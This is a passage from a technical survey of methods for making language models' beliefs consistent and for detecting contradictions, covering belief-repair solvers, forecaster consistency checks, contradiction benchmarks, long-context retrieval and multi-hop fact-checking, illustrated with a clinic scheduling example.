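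On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of a smaller version of Macaw from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When the hand-checked rules replaced the estimated ones, consistency rose slightly to 93.4%, but F1 fell to 86.2%.

ConCoRD's main limitation is that it compares statements two at a time. Mitchell and colleagues start from a conflict among three answers: a sparrow is a bird, birds have feet, and a sparrow does not have feet. A pairwise check can catch this if the second model has learned that birds have feet, because it can then label "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow does not have feet" as contradictory. But the second model has learned nothing similar about Dr Rao. If it labelled each pair of the clinic's three statements correctly, it would find no contradiction, and the solver would have nothing to repair. BeliefBank could represent the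 conflict only if someone entered the leaflet's statement as a rule.

### Rules that the model writes itself

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model produce both the statements and the rules. Their system, REFLEX, uses backward chaining, which starts from a conclusion and looks for premises that would support it.

One of their test questions offers three results of heating ice: its chemical make-up changes, it leaves a puddle, or it gets even colder. REFLEX handles it as follows:

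1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. The model writes premises that would together imply the statement. Here they are that heating ice makes it melt and that melting results in a puddle.
3. In separate queries, the model judges whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion.
4. The system repeats this for each premise, down to a fixed depth. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true.
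5. It adds a rule that exactly one option should be right, and a MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest repair.

The resulting network, called a belief graph, has more than 350 nodes on average. In the ice example, the model accepted both premises and the step from them to the conclusion, but rejected the conclusion itself. Accepting the conclusion was the repair with the lowest penalty, and it gave the right answer.

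The table gives results in percent on three sets of science and reasoning questions for Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022.

| Test | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy changed by at most one point, which on OBQA is five questions out of 500.

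### Why consistency can rise while accuracy stays put

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but a solver can remove the contradiction by changing a true statement instead. BeliefBank's rules were mostly correct and came from outside the model, so they tended to make the model's answers more accurate. In REFLEX, the same model supplies the premises, the rules and the confidence in each, so the same misunderstanding may affect all of them.

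For example, one question asks which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model at first correctly rejected river deltas, but it also gave high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver changed the answer to agree with those statements, which made it wrong.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the system had failed to generate an important rule. For instance, it concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because it hadn't generated the fact that people have two. In about another 30%, it kept a false belief because the model assigned it high confidence or there was too little evidence against it. Both kinds of mistake can remain even when the system's beliefs are consistent with each other.

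Consistency covers every applicable rule in the graph, while accuracy depends only on the option the system finally chooses, so the solver may repair a dozen minor beliefs about ice without affecting the answer. A system can even improve its consistency score by giving up its belief in a rule's premises, because the rule then no longer counts. At the extreme, a system that believed nothing would break no rules. REFLEX avoids this by pairing each statement with its negation, so that giving up one normally means accepting the other.

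A belief graph can still be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy, because a person can read it and find false beliefs. In a small test with BeliefBank, someone corrected the wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points, on top of the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves.

### Finding a conflict without written rules

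REFLEX and its predecessors can repair only conflicts that their lists of rules capture. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a method that needs no such list. A program chooses sets of claims, asks a language model only whether all the claims in each set can be true together, and uses the answers to locate the conflict.

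The aim is to keep as many claims as possible. If F is the full set and F′ is the part that the system keeps, the problem is

maximise |F′| such that F′ ∩ Cᵢ is consistent for every i

where each Cᵢ is a group of claims that ought to be consistent, such as the passages retrieved for one question.

To make a group of claims consistent, QXR has to remove at least one claim from every minimal inconsistent set, the kind of kernel that Hansson's semi-revision also looks for. The removed claims form what mathematicians call a hitting set. For example, when the Friday draft also conflicts with the infusion nurse's calendar, the draft alone is a hitting set. Finding the smallest hitting set is hard in general, so QXR repeatedly picks the claim involved in the most remaining conflicts as a shortcut.

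QXR asks the model whether each group is consistent. It finds one minimal conflict in each inconsistent group, then removes a hitting set for the conflicts it has found and checks again. It stops when the model judges every group consistent.

To find a conflict, QXR uses an algorithm from 2004 called QuickXplain. Suppose a group contains the leaflet, the car park's opening hours, the rota and the draft. The algorithm splits it into halves and first looks for the claims it needs from the first half, while keeping the second half in view:

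1. The opening hours, the rota and the draft are consistent without the leaflet, and adding the leaflet makes them inconsistent. The leaflet is therefore part of the conflict.
2. The leaflet, the rota and the draft are inconsistent without the opening hours, so the algorithm drops the opening hours.
3. The leaflet and the draft are consistent without the rota, so the rota is part of the conflict.
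4. The leaflet and the rota are consistent without the draft, so the draft is part of it too.

With only four claims this saves little, but in a larger group the algorithm can often discard half of the remaining claims after one query. If the model's judgements are correct, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to

I × m × k × log N

where I is the number of rounds, m the number of groups, k the size of the largest conflict found and N the number of claims. He and colleagues don't report how many queries their experiments actually used.

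The number of queries needed also has a proven lower limit. There are 4,060 ways to choose three claims from 30, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so no method can guarantee finding a single hidden conflict among three claims in fewer than 12 queries. Comparing every pair would take 435 queries and still miss a conflict that appears only when all three claims are read together. For 10,000 claims the lower limit is only 38 queries, whereas an agent with a window of 500 statements needs at least 8,046 windows to see every group of three together. But QXR's judge has to read the whole group in a single query, so the method reduces the number of queries but not the size of the context window needed.

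The researchers tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER, and from RAMDocs, a collection of retrieved documents that contradict each other. They compared it with giving the model all the claims in a single prompt and asking for a consistent list. In the table, precision is the percentage of kept claims that belong in the correct consistent set, and recall is the percentage of that set that the system kept.

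| Test and model | Single prompt: precision / recall | QXR: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7 / 61.7 | 97.5 / 95.7 |
| VitaminC, GPT-OSS-120B | 98.4 / 92.6 | 95.6 / 99.5 |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5 / 98.4 | 97.1 / 95.8 |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 / 81.4 | 88.7 / 85.4 |
| RAMDocs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.5 / 82.2 | 86.0 / 95.2 |

With a single prompt, the models often removed many claims that did not conflict with anything. QXR had a higher F1 score than the single prompt in 17 of 19 combinations of model and test. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 on FEVER and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RAMDocs.

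The comparison probably overstates QXR's advantage. The single prompt asked for a list of mutually consistent facts, not the largest such list, so a short list met the request. The model also had to copy out every claim it kept, and may have lost some in copying. But in a smaller test on VitaminC, five models prompted for all the mutually consistent facts still dropped more valid claims than they did with QXR in the main test.

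Every conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so those results don't show whether QXR can find conflicts among three or more, which it was developed to do. The experiments also treated all the claims as one group. In that setup, the algorithm as described would find one conflict per round and remove one claim before looking for other conflicts. In the clinic example, it might remove the rota, then find the conflict over the nurse and remove a second claim, when removing only the draft would have fixed both conflicts.

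The scores also don't measure truth. If two claims contradict each other, QXR gets full credit for removing either one. He et al. suggest giving each claim a penalty for removal, which would let the system keep a newer rota over an older one. Someone would again have to choose these weights.

### Consistent authors, inconsistent model

The voting paradox with three orderings of A, B and C explains how a language model can learn contradictory beliefs from texts that are each consistent. Betz and Richardson studied this effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022). The effect can also arise with the clinic's three statements. Suppose three people have written about the clinic.

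| | (a) Infusions only with Dr Rao on site | (b) Dr Rao never on site on Fridays | (c) Infusion on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | True | True | False |
| Second author | True | False | True |
| Third author | False | True | True |
| Majority | True | True | True |

Each author is consistent, but each of the three statements has majority support, and they can't all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can't arise from a conflict between only two statements, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to accept both.

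To test whether a model's beliefs follow such votes, Betz and Richardson trained 120 small models on texts by simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, using the artificial language of their later study. The models' confidence was close to the authors' votes on sentences that most authors had written about, but often far from the votes on other sentences. Some models failed up to one in five of the tests for circular orderings. Models tended to be more inconsistent when their authors' combined votes were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the explanation but doesn't account for most of the variation between models.

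The votes in the clinic example are consistent if they are read as probabilities. Each of the three statements has a probability of 2/3, and the probabilities of three statements that can't all be true can add up to as much as 2. The model contradicts itself only when it answers a plain yes to all three. Betz and Richardson's stricter test requires the two lowest probabilities to add up to no more than 1, and these votes exceed that limit by 1/3. Their measure therefore includes cases in which a model has faithfully recorded a disagreement among its sources.

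To reduce the inconsistency, they used reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. In this process, a person adjusts their beliefs to fit each other, a few at a time, until they no longer need to change any. Unlike AGM revision, it can start from inconsistent beliefs and doesn't need new information.

In their version, as in the later study, a model trains on texts generated from its own strongest beliefs. Their training runs for 600 rounds, and the software keeps only the best-scoring texts from each round. One group of models, trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed widely, failed about 15% of the ordering tests at first and fewer than 4% afterwards. Further training on the original texts didn't improve results comparably.

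The likely reason is that the models had learned to write simple arguments. A model starts from sentences it rates as probable and sometimes draws a conclusion it had rated as improbable. Training on that conclusion raises its probability, and the probabilities of other sentences shift accordingly. But the experiment had no correct ordering of the objects, so it can't show whether the models' ratings became more accurate.

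### Does a model accept what it generates?

A model can contradict itself by generating an answer that it rejects when asked to judge it. Researchers call the first role the generator and the second the validator. In the BeliefBank study, for example, a model agreed that oxygen is colourless but answered "blue" when asked what colour it is. It also answered "green" when asked for the colour of the gas that plants produce, although it had just named that gas as oxygen.

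A language model can write a premise and then judge it false when queried about it separately. REFLEX checks for this disagreement by querying the model about the truth of each premise it wrote. Without that check, the belief graph could contain plausible-sounding reasons that the model would judge false. Self-training can also reduce the disagreement. In Betz and Richardson's experiment, models became more confident in sentences they had written but initially judged false.

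At the clinic, a developer could ask the assistant when the next infusion is, then ask in a new session whether it is on Friday. If the assistant answers "Friday" and then "no", at least one answer is wrong. If it answers "Friday" and then "yes", we learn much less, because a validator that accepts too much, as Macaw did with the poodle and the bathroom, will often approve a wrong answer. The developer should therefore also ask about Tuesday and Wednesday, to see whether the assistant accepts those days too.

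### Checking forecasts before the event

Contradictions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check can't identify which.

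Fluri and colleagues first looked for such contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win, so the scores before and after should match. In 0.05% of 400,000 positions, or about 200, they differed by more than 0.25. So even a very capable system can make mistakes that a beginner could recognise. Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models from 2023, were very inconsistent forecasters. For instance, when the models predicted a sporting record for successive years, their predictions sometimes had the record getting worse, which is impossible.

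*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if a given party wins. If we sell it one ticket for each party, it pays $1.20 and gets back a dollar, so it loses 20 cents whoever wins.

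Their actual measure uses a market in which a trader who moves the price of a true statement from p to q earns ln(q / p). For a false statement, the trader earns ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)). If the trader moves both parties from 60% to 50%, the total profit is

ln(0.5 / 0.6) + ln(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 ≈ 0.041

whichever party wins. Paleka and colleagues count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, which is about the result for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for the two parties also miss 100% by ten points, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six times as large.

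They used ten checks on forecasters built from eight models of 2024. One check requires that

F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q)

where F is the forecast probability. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that Dr Rao comes in on Friday, and a 90% chance that the infusion goes ahead if she does, it must give a 72% chance that both happen.

More consistent forecasters tended to make more accurate predictions. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were hardly informative about accuracy. One reason may be that a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, but it fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing, so the correlation may not hold for very weak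 ones.

More recent tests apply the same idea to how a model's beliefs change. For example, the martingale experiments of 2025 and 2026 check whether beliefs drift in a predictable direction, which can also be done without knowing the correct answers.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not make it more accurate when Paleka and colleagues tried it. Their program generates related questions, checks whether someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee a profit, and adjusts the forecasts to remove that possibility. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not on the others.

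## Do models notice contradictions when the whole text fits in the window?

Suppose the clinic's assistant has the leaflet, the rota and its Friday answer in its context window, and someone asks whether they contradict each other. If it says no, it has failed to detect the conflict, because it had all the information it needed. To test this ability, researchers plant contradictions at known places in texts.

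### How researchers plant contradictions

Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) built a test set of this kind in *ContraDoc* with help from a language model. According to their poster, the model found statements in a document and wrote new ones that contradicted them. The researchers added each new statement to the document or replaced the original with it, and people checked the results.

In a 2023 study, GPT-4 was better at finding contradictions than the other models tested and could outperform people. But it was still unreliable, especially when a contradiction depended on nuance and context.

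Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reused the set in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. It has 449 documents with one planted sentence each and 442 with none, and the documents average 37.5 sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues list eight kinds of contradiction, which concern negation, numbers, content, opinions, emotions, relationships, facts about the world, and cause and effect.

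Some of these contradictions are plain, such as the statements that Zully donated a kidney and that she never did. Others depend on knowledge that isn't in the document. For example, the statements that Jane and Tom are married and that Jane is Tom's sister conflict only if we add that siblings don't marry, which the model has to supply from its weights.

### Why one score isn't enough

When a test asks only whether a text contains a contradiction, the F1 score can make a useless method look good. A program that flagged every document in ContraDoc as contradictory would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50.4% and an F1 score of 67.0%. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 90B, a 2024 model, and its F1 score was only 65.7%, although its answers were correct far more often than the program's would be.

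A correct verdict doesn't show that the model found the planted conflict, so researchers also need to check which sentences it points to.

### Contradictions in one document, two or three

A clinic's assistant will often have to compare several documents that a search has found. Developers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, planted three kinds of contradiction in sets of documents:

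- **Within one document.** A model picked a sentence, reversed its meaning and wrote a paragraph that continued from the reversed sentence. The researchers added this paragraph to the original document.
- **Between two documents.** They made the conflicting paragraph in the same way but put it elsewhere in the set.
- **Conditional on a third document.** A model wrote three documents, of which the first two could both be true unless the third was true as well.

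In one example of a conditional contradiction, the first document says that the Smiths always take winter vacations in the tropics, the second says that they enjoy skiing every winter, and the third says that they take only one vacation a year, in winter.

Checking N documents separately takes N calls to the model, checking every pair takes N(N − 1)/2, and checking every group of three takes N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6. For 20 documents, that is 20, 190 and 1,140 calls. Gokul and colleagues instead gave the model the whole set in one prompt and asked whether the documents contained conflicting information.

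The table gives results in percent for three models from 2024, with a basic prompt and with an added instruction to think step by step. The last three columns show the share of each kind of contradiction that the model detected. The last column is approximate because it comes from subtracting the other two kinds from the overall total.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | One document | Two documents | Three documents |
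|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, basic | 90.1 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 95.1 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 83.1 | 44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 94.8 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 64.0 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 91.6 | 53.5 | 33.3 | 89.0 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 98.7 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 48.8 | 14 |

When these models reported a contradiction, they were nearly always right, but they missed many. Telling them to think step by step nearly doubled Claude 3 Sonnet's recall but cut Llama's by more than half.

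The high precision depends partly on how common contradictions were in the test. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent sets. Since 62.5% of the sets contained a contradiction, false alarms were a small share of its warnings. If one set in 100 contained a contradiction, as might happen in a well-run clinic, only about one warning in ten would be right.

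All the models were best at detecting conflicts between two documents. Gokul and colleagues say conflicts within one document were generally the hardest to detect, but the totals imply that Claude 3 Sonnet, with the basic prompt, did even worse on conflicts among three documents.

The results for three documents are hard to interpret because some of the planted conflicts may not be conflicts. Two experts looked at 40 of them and identified a contradiction in only 17. In one published example, two documents are the same paragraph about a painter, and the third says that he devotes all his time to a single pursuit. All three could be true. The Smiths could also ski every winter without a second vacation if they lived near a slope. The clinic's three statements would make a better test because no extra detail could make them all true.

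The models were also poor at identifying the type of contradiction when told there was one. The best accuracy was 40.1%, lower than the 42.1% they would have scored by always answering "within one document".

### Quoting the sentences that conflict

To find out whether a model has located a contradiction, Tan and colleagues compare the sentences it quotes with the planted ones. If E is the set of planted sentences and Ê the set that the model quotes, their three measures for a document are

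evidence hit = 1 if E ⊆ Ê, and 0 otherwise

evidence precision = |E ∩ Ê| / |Ê|

evidence recall = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

A model could get a perfect hit rate by quoting the whole document, which wouldn't help a reader. Evidence precision penalises this. But a model that quotes only one of five planted sentences has perfect precision, so evidence recall matters too.

Several methods were tested on ContraDoc with two models from 2024. In self-criticism, the model was given its first answer again and told to keep it if very confident and otherwise to update it. The table gives percentages.

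| Model and method | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents wrongly flagged | Planted sentence quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 76.3 | 39.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | 78.7 | 29.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 67.0 | 14.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, one answer | 61.6 | 25.4 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, self-criticism | 26.7 | 11.9 | 19.6 |

With one answer, GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents but quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6%. So in about three in ten of its correct verdicts, it pointed to the wrong place.

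Self-criticism made both models less likely to report a contradiction. GPT-4o had been raising many false alarms, so its overall accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.5%. Llama also raised fewer false alarms, but it lost more than half of its correct detections, and its overall accuracy fell from 68.1% to 57.7%.

ContraDoc's scores for evidence precision look worse than they should. It counts only the planted sentence as evidence, but its prompt tells the model to quote the sentences that contradict each other. A model that correctly quotes both sentences therefore gets 50% precision.

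Tan and colleagues also joined pairs of contradictory documents, so each new document had two planted sentences. GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of the joined documents but never quoted both planted sentences. It usually quoted about two sentences, so it may have stopped after finding one contradiction.

To find the rest, they developed a method called redact-and-retry. A program deletes the sentences the model has quoted and queries the model again, repeating this until the model finds no more contradictions. An optional final call asks the model to keep only the sentences that really are inconsistent. The table gives GPT-4o's results on the joined documents.

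| Method | Both planted sentences quoted | Share of planted sentences quoted | Sentences quoted per flagged document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0% | 35.1% | 2.0 |
| Redact-and-retry | 35.1% | 57.6% | 7.9 |
| Redact-and-retry with the final call | 5.4% | 37.8% | 2.5 |

The final call removed most of the benefit, perhaps partly because the model saw only the quoted sentences and not the document they came from. If an earlier answer had quoted only one side of a contradiction, the model could not compare it with the other side. Tan and colleagues prefer the version with the final call because it gives the reader less to check, but someone who needs to find every conflict would do better without it.

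Deleting sentences can also hide a conflict when two conflicts share a sentence. At the clinic, the Friday draft is part of two conflicts, one with the leaflet and the rota and another with the nurse's calendar. If the model quotes the draft when reporting the first conflict, the program deletes it, and the model can no longer find the second.

### Models that contradict their own stories

A model can also contradict itself while writing, even though everything it has written so far is in its context window. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, studied this with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The requests cover four tasks:

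- Generation (751 requests) gives the model a minimal plot and leaves the rest to it.
- Continuation (432) asks it to complete a story from an opening fragment.
- Expansion (422) asks it to turn an outline into a full story.
- Completion (395) gives it the beginning and the ending and asks for what comes between.

They sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes.

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
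| Timeline and plot | Dates and times; durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; faulty cause and effect; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | Memories; knowledge; changing skills; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Rules of the world; social norms; geography |
| Facts and details | Appearance; names; quantities |
| Narrative and style | Point of view; tone; writing style |

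Some of these aren't logical contradictions. If a writer introduces a mysterious letter and never mentions it again, the story may be unsatisfying, but all its statements could still be true.

A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini looks for errors in each category, compares suspicious passages in pairs, and records the conflicting quotations with an explanation. Because the stories differ in length, Li, Guo and colleagues report detected errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, with 0.113, or about one error in every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and the weakest models had more than 3. Errors were most common in factual details and timelines. Most models did worst on generation, though GPT-5 did worst on completion.

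The researchers validated the checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, and 88.4% of the errors it reported were planted. Its recall was highest for factual details, at 62.5%, and lowest for narrative and style, at 35.0%. If it performs equally well on ordinary stories, the true error rates are about 1.6 times the detected rates.

Two professional web novelists checked the same stories and found 13.9% of the planted errors on average. This is a weak standard for human performance, because they were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days. Someone with more time could probably find many more errors.

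The number of detected errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story. A longer story has more sentences that could be wrong, so this doesn't show that models become less consistent as they write. If every pair of statements were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would produce about four times as many errors. The proportional growth suggests that models avoid most of the additional conflicts that a longer story makes possible.

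Li, Guo and colleagues also recorded where each fact first appeared and where the story contradicted it. The table gives average positions as percentages of the story's length. The gap is the average distance between the two passages.

| Kind of error | Original fact | Contradiction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 |
| Dates and times | 22.6 | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| Characters' memories | 21.8 | 38.2 | 25.4 |
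| Names | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 |
| Point of view | 13.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

In a 9,000-word story, a geographical contradiction was on average about 2,800 words from the original fact. Shifts in point of view usually happened close together, so checking each paragraph separately might catch them, but it would miss most errors about places and dates.

The contradictions were mostly between a third and halfway through the story, which is surprisingly early. If we picked two points in a story at random, the later one would on average be two thirds of the way through. Models may really make more mistakes in the earlier range, but the checker is also a language model and may have overlooked more errors near the end. The published validation doesn't report results by position, so we can't separate these explanations.

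In two Qwen3 models, average uncertainty about the next token was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole story. The researchers suggest triggering a check when uncertainty is high. However, names and numbers may be hard to predict even when they are right, so this could also interrupt many correct passages.

### Does a longer text hide the evidence?

To measure the effect of length, researchers have to keep the task the same while they add text. In the clinic example, they could give a model the same leaflet, rota and draft, first alone and then among hundreds of pages about parking and insurance. They could also move the rota from the beginning to the middle or the end.

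*Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the effect of a document's position in the prompt well known. They moved the document containing the answer to different places. The models of that time generally answered best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle.

Searching a long text can be too easy a test when the question and the relevant passage share words, so Ali Modarressi and colleagues made NoLiMa (2025), a test in which the two have few words in common. Most of the models they tested did well on short texts but much worse on long ones. Models may have the same difficulty with contradictions, because conflicting statements need not share obvious words. For example, "Dr Rao teaches at the university on Fridays" conflicts with the Friday infusion appointment at the clinic but mentions neither infusions nor the clinic.

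Gokul and colleagues found little sign that contradictions between documents were harder to detect when the documents were far apart. Most models did equally well or slightly better with distant documents. Claude 3 Sonnet did 18.8 percentage points better on them with the basic prompt, but only 0.7 points better when it reasoned step by step. The documents came from HotpotQA, whose passages are short, so even the distant ones were probably close together compared with the length of a modern context window. Longer conflicting passages were somewhat harder to detect. Llama 3.3 70B detected 61.8% of conflicts when the planted passage had at most 50 words and 53.4% when it had more than 150.

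Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of length on retrieval in *GoLongRL*. They gave two Qwen3 models MRCR, a test of retrieving information from a long text, before and after extra training on long inputs of up to 160,000 tokens.

| Model | 128,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 23.4 | 4.9 |
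| Qwen3-30B | 24.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 37.5 | 9.1 |

Extra training improved the scores, but they all still fell steeply on the longest texts. The models were small, and the longest texts were several times longer than any used in that training.

Models are quickly getting better at retrieval. In Lv and colleagues' main comparison on MRCR, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4 and the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 96.1. But on CorpusQA, which requires reasoning across many documents, Qwen3.5-4B scored only 70.5. Finding a contradiction is more like the CorpusQA task, because the model has to combine passages after finding them.

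None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 miss a contradiction in a long text. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on one of the QXR tests, but it had only about 30 claims to compare. Anthropic's general warning about long contexts suggests that length still matters, but we don't know how much it affects the newest models' ability to notice contradictions.

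### Training models to find conflicts

One of the tasks Lv and colleagues used for training was to list every pair of conflicting articles in a long text. The reward was an F1 score, so the model lost reward both for missing a conflict and for reporting one that wasn't there.

This task was a small part of the full training set, which has 22,965 examples of nine types, including retrieval, multiple-choice questions, calculations and summaries. After training, Qwen3-30B's average score on six long-context tests rose from 60.1 to 69.8. Qwen3-4B, trained on 8,000 of the examples, rose from 53.0 to 62.2, and to 63.0 with an improved training method.

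Most of the larger model's gain came from MRCR, where its score rose from 41.6 to 81.6. Its score on CorpusQA rose only from 70.5 to 73.6. Lv and colleagues don't report a separate score for finding conflicts, so we don't know whether the models got better at it or whether practising it contributed to their other gains.

The answer format also limits what a model can learn from this task. A model that lists inconsistent pairs can report that last year's rota conflicts with this year's, but it cannot correctly report the conflict among the leaflet, the rota and the Friday appointment, because any two of them are consistent. To train a model to find that kind of conflict, developers would have to let it list groups of three or more and reward it for naming the whole group.

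## How is knowledge chosen when it does not fit in the window?

A clinic's rotas, leaflets and patient messages may contain far more text than a million-token window can hold, so something has to select what the model will read before the assistant can check its Friday answer. A search tool can look for passages related to the answer. The model can also summarise what it has already read, or read the files in parts and combine the results. Alternatively, a separate program can record which claims depend on which, so the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation.

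### Searching with the draft

Retrieval for checking an answer usually works like this:

1. Before any question arrives, a program cuts the files into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The assistant splits its draft into claims, and the embedding model turns each claim into a vector too.
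3. The program ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the claim's vector.
4. The model reads the top few passages alongside the draft and judges whether they support or contradict it.

The usual measure of closeness between a claim's vector q and a passage's vector d is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

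Many systems also rank passages by the words they share with the claim, which helps with names. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, combine the two rankings by giving each passage the score

Σ 1 / (60 + r)

where r is its position in each list, counting from zero. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 0.0323, slightly more than one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, at 0.0312. A second model then reorders the candidates, and the model that judges the claim reads at most eight of them.

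*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early system, trained a model to decide when to search. It added special markers to the training text to record whether a search would help, whether a passage was relevant and how fully the passage supported the next sentence. After training, the model produced these markers as it wrote. When it called for a search, it wrote one possible next sentence for each retrieved passage, graded the sentences and kept the best.

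The smaller version of Self-RAG, with 7 billion parameters, correctly judged 72.4% of a set of public health claims. The same base model scored 64.3% when it was trained on the same examples without the markers and always received search results. On a test of long answers with sources, 66.9% of Self-RAG's citations supported their sentences, compared with 5.0% of the other model's. But Self-RAG grades each sentence against one passage at a time, so it would miss the conflict among the Friday answer, the leaflet and the rota.

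### Why the assistant needs a second search

Searching with the draft "the next infusion is on Friday" should bring up the leaflet, which mentions infusions. The rota mentions Fridays, but so do hundreds of old appointments, so the rota may not be among the top eight results. A search for "Dr Rao" would easily find the rota, but the assistant has to read the leaflet first to learn that she matters.

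The assistant therefore has to search once with the draft and again with a query it writes after reading the leaflet, such as "Is Dr Rao on site on Fridays?" Researchers call each search a hop. The system in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes up to three hops. It searches first with the question, and a language model writes each later query from what the earlier searches found. Each hop returns up to ten documents, and the system stops early if a hop finds nothing new.

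Pavlíček and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a system needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The researchers compared a single search with four ways of continuing it.

| Method | How it chooses the next search | What it might do at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive gate | The model judges whether the passages are enough and, if not, names the missing fact | Reads the leaflet, then asks when Dr Rao is on site |
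| Question ledger | The model writes up to three questions in advance, then one follow-up for each question still open | Asks when the clinic gives infusions, then perhaps asks about Dr Rao |
| Dependency controller | The model plans up to four steps, and the program puts each answer into the next query | Asks who must be on site, gets "Dr Rao", then asks when she is there |
| Tool agent | The model chooses its own operations, with up to six searches | Could follow any of these routes |

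Even if the second search finds the rota, the system may drop it again. The gate and the ledger pick the final passages by comparing every candidate with the original claim. The Friday draft doesn't mention Dr Rao, so the rota may still score badly. The dependency controller deals with this by keeping the passages in a completed chain together.

### Do extra searches improve the verdict?

Pavlíček and colleagues tested these methods on 293 claims with one open 9-billion-parameter model. They first used small stores of passages taken from the human-annotated evidence. A single search that combined both rankings found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so further searches could add little. The other methods made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy.

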